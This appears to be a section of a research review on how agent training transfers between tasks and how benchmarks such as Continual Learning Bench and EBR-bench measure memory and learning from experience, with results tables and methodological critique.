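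### Adding games to mathematics training

Training on a mixture of mathematics and games gave larger gains. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone or on mathematics plus three games: Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Sudoku and Minesweeper. One copy was rewarded only for winning a game. For another, a program that can solve the game scored every move: +1 for a move the program would choose, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one. In Sudoku, a correct entry still scored 0 if an easier cell was available, and a wrong entry scored −1.

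| Training | Average of seven reasoning tests | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.47 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 49.34 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for winning | 51.32 | 11.0 | 32.8 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 52.75 | 16.1 | 42.0 | 1.3 |

Adding games with a reward for each move raised the average score across seven tests by 3.41 points over training on mathematics alone. Adding the games accounted for 1.98 points, and rewarding individual moves accounted for the other 1.43. About 60% of the total gain came from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 43.7% to 58.1%. The average gain on the other six was about 1.6 points. BIG-Bench Hard includes many logic puzzles, so this may be transfer between fairly similar skills. The researchers also ran that test only once per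 model.

The 1.43-point gain is even less certain. It comes entirely from BIG-Bench Hard and two sets of 30 competition problems, while the other four tests combined show a small net loss. As with ACT, the reported variation comes from repeating the tests, not the training. The copies that played games also received more training in total, because they got the same amount of mathematics training plus the games.

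On ALFWorld, training on mathematics alone raised success by about 10 points, and adding the games with a reward for each move raised it another 4.5. The model succeeded only 1.3% of the time before training, so learning to reply in the right form could explain much of the first gain. WebShop, a simulated online shop, gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's requirements. Adding the games almost doubled partial credit compared with mathematics alone, but the rate of fully correct purchases stayed around 1%.

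Yuan and colleagues also trained a larger Qwen model on airline and retail customer service, then tested it on telecoms. RL with a reward only at the end of each task raised success on new airline tasks from 26.1% to 34.8% but lowered success on telecoms tasks from 20.2% to 13.5%. When a stronger model judged each step, success reached 46.4% on airline tasks and 22.5% on telecoms, but the share of telecoms tasks solved on all three tries still fell from 7.0% to 4.4% (from eight tasks to five). Most of the improvement was in the domains where the model had trained, even though telecoms was also customer service.

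### Locating, planning and recovering from errors on a screen

An agent that operates websites and apps has to find the right item on the screen, decide what to do next and notice when an action has failed. The best evidence on planning comes from *Breaking the Data Barrier* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a planning model looked at a screenshot and described an action, such as "click the Issues tab", and a second model found where on the screen to do it. The researchers kept the second model fixed and gave the planner an extra stage of training on one of 11 kinds of data, then trained every version on the same 56,000 examples of operating websites and phones.

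| Extra training for the planner | WebArena success (websites) | AndroidWorld success (phones) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Mathematics in text | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Mathematics with images | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Predicting what code does | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Understanding screenshots | 7.1 | 14.0 |
| Charts and documents | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Mixture of mathematics and code | 9.5 | 21.2 |

Training on text-only mathematics helped on both websites and phones. Since the locating model didn't change, the gain must have come from the planner. On phones, training on screenshots added 5.0 points, almost as much as the 5.4 from text mathematics, so only the website results support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training on screenshots helps much less than training on reasoning.

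The single-dataset gains are also small. The percentages imply about 111 phone tasks and 211 website tasks, so the text mathematics dataset raised the number of completed tasks by about six on phones and ten on websites. The paper gives two website scores, 10.9% and 8.5%, for what appears to be the same set-up. The mixture's 12-point gain on phones is harder to attribute to chance.

Transfer also depended on the examples of operating screens that the researchers mixed into the extra training stage. Without them, training on text mathematics left the phone score at 9.0%, the same as with no extra training. Mathematics may help only if the model practises applying it to screens at the same time, or the additional screen practice may have produced part of the gain. The screen practice can't explain the differences between datasets, because all of them had screen examples mixed in.

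Evidence on locating items on screen is less direct, because tests on a new platform also change the menus, applications and conventions. *UltraCUA* (2025) trained an existing screen-operating model to combine clicks with direct calls to software. The model's score on OSWorld, which runs on Linux, rose from 23.4% to 28.9%. Its score on Windows, for which it had no specific training, rose from 18.1% to 21.7%. These are relative gains of about 24% and 20%, so most of the improvement carried over. But the model could have improved by using direct calls better, without getting better at locating items.

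Skill on one platform still doesn't guarantee skill on another. *UI-TARS* (January 2025) reported that Claude's computer use was strong on websites but weak on phones. *OS-Omni* (2026) found a similar problem in three much stronger frontier models, which it tested on long workflows across several systems. All three beat people on Linux, but the best results were 25.6 points below people on macOS and 33.5 below on iOS. OSWorld has given developers a strong reason to train on Linux.

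Recovery from errors seems to depend heavily on the training method. In ALFWorld, an imitation-trained model repeated the same failed action more than 30 times. A model trained with ACT, imitation and RL met the same kind of failure, identified that it was in the wrong place, and walked to the table. Liu, Liu and colleagues think imitation fails here because the expert examples contain no failures. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on a screen-operating model, also credits RL for the model's error recovery, planning and task tracking. This is the developers' own explanation, and better recovery in the environments used for RL isn't evidence that it transfers to new ones.

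In a few examples, the ability to recover from mistakes transferred. When Zhang and colleagues' agents landed on the wrong page while trying to post on Reddit, the one trained on mathematics noticed that there was no submit button and looked for one, while the one without that training scrolled up and down. Frontier models still make mistakes of this kind. In *OS-Omni*, one agent sent the same bank transfer twice, and another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a different booking was missing.

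Developers can also add error checking as a separate component. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) keeps the agent the same and adds a judge that chooses the best of three complete attempts. This improved results by 3.5% on Android and 6.4% on Windows, so the judge can help on more than one platform. However, this method doesn't teach the agent to recover during an attempt, and it isn't safe for tasks like real bank transfers because the agent would make the transfer three times.

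Some agents trained to operate screens also do well on tasks that don't involve one. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that its model scored 47.5% on OSWorld, 45.3% on Terminal-Bench and 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and describes substantial transfer from general RL to agentic tasks. But ByteDance also trained on chat and reasoning data and combined the weights of several specialised agents, so the scores show that one model can both operate screens and write software, but not that learning the first taught it the second.

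### What decides whether training transfers

Training seems to transfer much better between tasks that share an interface. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. Training the larger model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard WebShop tasks by 60 points. On average, the smaller model gained 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3.3 in the others, while the larger gained 41 and 3.4. Tasks in the same environment also share a subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

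One case suggests that the interface a model trains on can hurt its performance elsewhere. After training in BabyAI, a grid world, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which the model came to rely on. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

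Developers can sometimes give an agent the same interface for different tasks. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that works only from screenshots and scored 60.1% on OSWorld and 87.1% on AndroidWorld without training for either benchmark. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) extends the idea to four computer-vision competitions. The researchers wrote an application for each competition so that the same agent could use a mouse and keyboard for tasks such as exploring a 3D scene and selecting regions of it. Some of the credit belongs to these applications, because their designers had already put each problem into a form the agent could handle.

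If a model can use the new task's interface, training is more likely to produce a larger gain when the two tasks share steps. In Xi and colleagues' study, training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its WebShop score by 18.5 points, one of the largest gains they found. The untrained agent pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. That skill is useful in both environments, even though they look different.

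*InsightEmb* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates a single reasoning step, selecting relevant advice. Before each action, a separate model chooses which advice the agent sees from a written list. The researchers trained only this selector, and only on mathematics, to match a half-solved problem with the rule needed to continue. Compared with the untrained selector, the trained one raised the agent's ALFWorld success by about 5 points. It also raised the WebShop score from 18.4 to 31.7 with long pieces of advice and from 28.3 to 32.1 with short ones. But the agent scored 31.0 on WebShop with no advice, so the training there mostly prevented bad advice from doing harm.

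How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to which steps they share. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models in four environments, repeating each experiment three times. Training on the puzzle game Sokoban lowered a model's score on simulated laboratory tasks from 18.0% to 13.0%. Training on ALFWorld's household tasks, which look much more like laboratory work, lowered it to 10.0%. The researchers suggest that training preserves other skills better when the environment requires long plans and contains a lot of information to sort through, but four environments are too few to establish this.

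Training in varied environments has so far done more to prevent losses than to improve performance in new environments. In Xi and colleagues' study, models trained in five environments one after another kept most of what they had learned and did about as well as models trained on a mixture of them. But adding an environment didn't always help elsewhere. A model trained on a crafting game scored 38.3% on WebShop, then 23.0% after further training in BabyAI.

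Liu, Guan and colleagues tested an easier way to add variety, which was to put irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, into what the agent reads during training. In all six comparisons, this raised the combined score in the environments where the model hadn't trained. For example, one model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld before training on WebShop, 10.8% after training without the added details, and 17.8% after training with them.

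## Tests of memory and learning from experience

In the training experiments, researchers change a model's weights and then test it, but learning from experience has to happen while the system is in use. Most benchmarks can't detect it because they give a system one attempt at each task and clear its memory between tasks. Suppose one system succeeds on 60% of a company's jobs in its first week and on 60% a month later, while another starts at 40% and reaches 80%. A single-attempt benchmark would rank the first system higher and would not show the second system's improvement.

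A repeated-trial test gives a system a series of related tasks and access to its earlier attempts. The simplest measure is the slope of its scores. If $r_t$ is the score on attempt $t$, researchers can fit the line $r_t = a + bt$, where $a$ is roughly the system's starting score and $b$ is how much the score improves per attempt. A single-attempt benchmark measures only something close to $a$.

The slope is misleading if the later tasks are harder or easier than the early ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, avoid this problem by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once without. They measure the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

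$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}}$$

If a system averages 40 points out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%.

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six series, according to its leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. Each series has a hidden structure that a model can't know from pretraining. In one, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may use up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. In another series, the system maps radio transmitters over 90 scans. Transmitters often go silent for long periods, so it must remember earlier scans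 to keep them on the map.

### Keeping the history in the context window

A system can use its past by keeping it in the context window, writing notes about it, or updating its weights. The first method is the simplest. The scaffold leaves earlier attempts in the model's input, where they affect the tokens it predicts. An error message from the third task can change what the model does in the thirtieth, even though its weights stay the same.

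This method loses nothing until the window is full, but the amount the model has to read grows quickly. If each attempt adds 20,000 tokens and the model reads the whole history once per attempt, ten attempts require reading 1.1 million tokens and 40 attempts require 16.4 million, about 15 times as many. Developers can lower the price of this reading by storing intermediate results.

The best current models are very good at finding old text, as GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score shows, but using that text to improve their performance is harder. The table lists the gains on Continual Learning Bench, with 95% intervals where Asawa and colleagues report them.

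| Model | Whole history in context | Model's own notes | Other memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code: 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0: 20.2% ± 5.9; Codex: 14.6%; ACE: 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | – |

Every system improved with experience, but the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is mostly true, but Mem0, which automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, matched the full history on GPT-5.4 at the same cost, about $18 per run. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, cost $62.80 and gained less than half as much.

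Stronger models didn't learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. A high starting score can't easily explain this, because the formula measures each model's gain relative to its own room for improvement. The result could still depend on the choice of tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions, which together account for about three-quarters of its total gain across the six series. On a series about disease outbreaks, even the best system learned almost nothing, apparently because it relied on misleading correlations in the data.

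Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first task after a change in the environment separately from the gain on later tasks. The first-task gain shows whether old lessons still help, and the later gain shows how quickly the system learns new ones. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no first-task gain, so nearly all its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the best at carrying lessons over, though it adapted less well to new information.

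These results are for models released between December 2025 and April 2026. Snorkel AI still lists Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 at the top of this benchmark, while its other leaderboards include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Writing and rereading notes

Notes are shorter than the full history and can outlast any context window. But the model has to predict what will matter. It loses anything it leaves out, and a mistaken conclusion in the notes can keep causing errors.

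LongMemEval, a common test of memory systems, consists of questions about earlier conversations with a user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the five abilities it covers: storing facts, combining information from several conversations, tracking when things happened, updating facts that have changed, and indicating when the answer isn't there. Memory systems have scored between 68% and 85%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026), which also points out that every answer is something the conversation literally contained. A system can therefore do well without learning any general lesson from its past. In real work, even a system with perfect storage can fail if it retrieves irrelevant notes, or so many that they crowd the context window.

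The clearest comparison between notes and a preserved context comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games scored on how few actions a system needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two set-ups. In the first, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the second, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and OpenAI's software compacted long histories.

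| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning and context kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, more reasoning usually helped a lot, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. This suggests that good reasoning can partly make up for poor memory, either because the model writes better notes or because it can work out again what it didn't write down. When the model kept its context, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, but those scores were so close to 100% that more reasoning couldn't have raised them much.

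At maximum effort, the notes-only run cost about $26,000, while the run that kept its context cost about $17,000. On the games that both set-ups solved, keeping the context used 49% fewer tokens. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the gain from memory, because no run removes the model's memory entirely.

### EBR-bench

EBR-bench tests whether notes let a model master a difficult skill. In the board game Earthborne Rangers, a player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. The benchmark uses only the game's opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, mostly text, and hard enough that mastering it can take dozens of playthroughs.

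At launch in July 2026, models played the segment 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They were encouraged to take notes and told that only the last fifth of the games would count. Over 30 games, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives an experienced player achieved.

The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also explored too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest may allow twice the score of the weakest, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games.

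Epoch AI then gave the models written advice from an experienced player, which raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. If bad notes had been the whole problem, this advice should have helped much more. A later guide with step-by-step instructions did help more, so the models seem to have had trouble turning general advice into good play.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start. Epoch AI found no sign that learning during the test had improved over the previous year, when scores for reasoning and agentic work rose quickly. This is evidence against a single ability that raises all scores, but it is fairly weak because the launch results came from only one to three runs per model.

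*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure, the learning score, which Epoch AI introduced on 27 July, almost four weeks after the launch. A model plays ten games, of which the last two count. In a separate run, it plays only two games and has to score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is the best result from the last two games of the long run minus the best result from the short run. A model that reaches 12 objectives after practice and 7 without it has a learning score of 5.

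In July, learning scores were either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one set-up, and other frontier models had gained between 2 and 3. Epoch AI observes that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. On Continual Learning Bench, however, the stronger of two related models learned less. The results may differ because the newest models, which that benchmark hasn't tested, are better at learning. The tests also require different skills. A model can write down which database table contains prices, but to play a board game well it must apply its lessons in new situations.

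For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and let them play up to ten games with nearly the same information as the models. Since GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored above the median person and occasionally matched the best one. It is harder to compare how much people and models learned. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI subtracted their first two scores from their last two. The participants knew that the first games wouldn't count and may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their learning.

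The set-up can affect scores as much as the model does. When the scaffold compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the model's context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most models gained from practice. A longer history evidently helps some models and hurts others.

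Part of GPT-6 Astra's early success came from discovering one overpowered card. According to Epoch AI's author page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers, the model got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card. Epoch AI banned it so that the benchmark would test a wider range of skills. The ban is reasonable, but finding such a card is also a kind of learning, and the best human player used it too.

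An outside audit by Generality Labs found that EBR-bench may underestimate what models can learn. Agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, and the auditors suggested forcing them to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this without help. EBR-bench scores therefore show how well models learn with simple software around them, and the same models might learn more with better software.

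### The zero for memory in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that memory has fallen behind other capabilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, worth 10 points each, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of factor analysis.

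| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Between the two models, the mathematics score rose from 4 to full marks while the memory storage score stayed at zero. But much of this contrast comes from the scoring rules, which require the storage tests to take place in a new session with external tools switched off. In one test, the AI meets several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, has to say which of them is the botanist. A model whose weights don't change can't carry that information into a new session without outside help,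 so it will score zero however well it reasons.

A simple file of notes would be enough for some of these tests, such as remembering for a week how a user likes to sign emails. Allowing notes could therefore raise the score without any change to the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the framework for letting its designers decide such memory conditions and how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and colleagues justify the strict rule by arguing that long contexts and external search are "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area masks a weakness in another.

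The division into ten abilities also affects the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that an older version of the theory of human abilities has a single factor for storing and retrieving long-term memories. With the two combined, GPT-5 would have 4 points out of 20 for long-term memory instead of a zero, and its total over nine equally weighted abilities would be 61%. The mathematics tests stop at about undergraduate level, so a model that can prove new theorems gets no extra credit, and the table understates how far mathematics has moved ahead.

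Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting abilities equally lets other strengths hide a complete lack of memory, and that the framework tests each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Testing only once is a particular problem for memory, because a single test can show whether a system remembers a correction but not whether it makes fewer mistakes as corrections accumulate.

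Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models with fixed weights would still score zero for storage if evaluators counted notes as an external tool, even models that now improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers.

### Updating the weights

Changing the weights is the only one of the three methods that could store a skill without keeping any text about it. The system trains on its own experience, and the changes affect everything it does afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The drawbacks of changing the weights include the training required, the need for a separate set of changes for every user whose experience should stay private, and catastrophic forgetting.

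The type of training strongly affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of copies with SFT or RL, using different settings. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. A method that learns less may also forget less, so they used the range of settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. RL preserved the old abilities much better. With SFT on mathematics, even small gains came with large losses in other abilities.

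Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on the divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. This could be useful to developers because they can measure the divergence during training without testing every old skill.

A small experiment with images shows why the two methods differ. A network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit was a correct label for an even image. RL rewards whichever correct label the network already tends to choose, so the network changes little. SFT imposes particular labels, which might require the network to call a 4 an 8, so it has to change much more. The researchers also tracked how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, and KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

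SFT can also limit forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave it the correct labels that required the least change, it forgot even less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with RL did about as well as RL. Lai and colleagues had proposed that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a version of RL that ignores wrong answers, and it stayed close to the original model too. RL's protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from training on the model's own attempts.

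These results make continual weight updates look more practical, but they come from learning one new task at a time. A deployed system might have to learn thousands, and small amounts of forgetting could add up. RL also needs a reward, which everyday work often doesn't provide. Nor does RL prevent all forgetting, since instruction following got worse after mathematics training. Larger models tend to forget less, according to earlier work that Shenfeld and colleagues cite, but that isn't evidence that better reasoning reduces forgetting.

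Newer methods include self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, and sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of the model. Asawa and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge such methods by how well a model absorbs facts or performs a new task after training on examples of it. Those tests don't show whether a system improves over a long series of related jobs.

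### Is continual learning a separate missing ability?

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, but they expect ordinary engineering to fix most other weaknesses, including vision and false statements. They regard long contexts as impractical over weeks or months and favour a dedicated memory, perhaps with lasting changes to the weights. Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

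Others expect methods close to current ones to be enough. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in August 2025 that models already "learn within the context". Amodei suggested that developers could train models to do this better, or update the models' weights while the models work. The two sides therefore agree on many possible methods and disagree mainly about how much remains to be invented.

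The EBR-bench results since July 2026 favour Amodei's side. Within about three months, models went from no measurable learning to gains of several objectives, using only notes and compacted histories, with no weight updates during the test. But ten board games are a much smaller challenge than a year in a job, where notes would pile up, go out of date and contradict each other. The auditors found some of these problems in a single run.

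Frequent retraining could provide some of what notes can't, and it can raise performance quickly. On Epoch AI's benchmark for the card game Slay the Spire, frontier models went within months from barely winning to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. But a user would have to wait for the next release to benefit from a lesson, and a developer can't teach a model a company's private habits without access to that company's data.

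Retraining can also make a model better at learning from notes, which may be how the newest models improved at Earthborne Rangers. If so, continual learning is partly a skill that developers can train in advance, like tool use. It would still be unclear whether notes can hold everything a worker learns in a year. Continual Learning Bench can't yet be used to find out, because its longest series has 90 tasks and none of the systems tested on it updates its weights.
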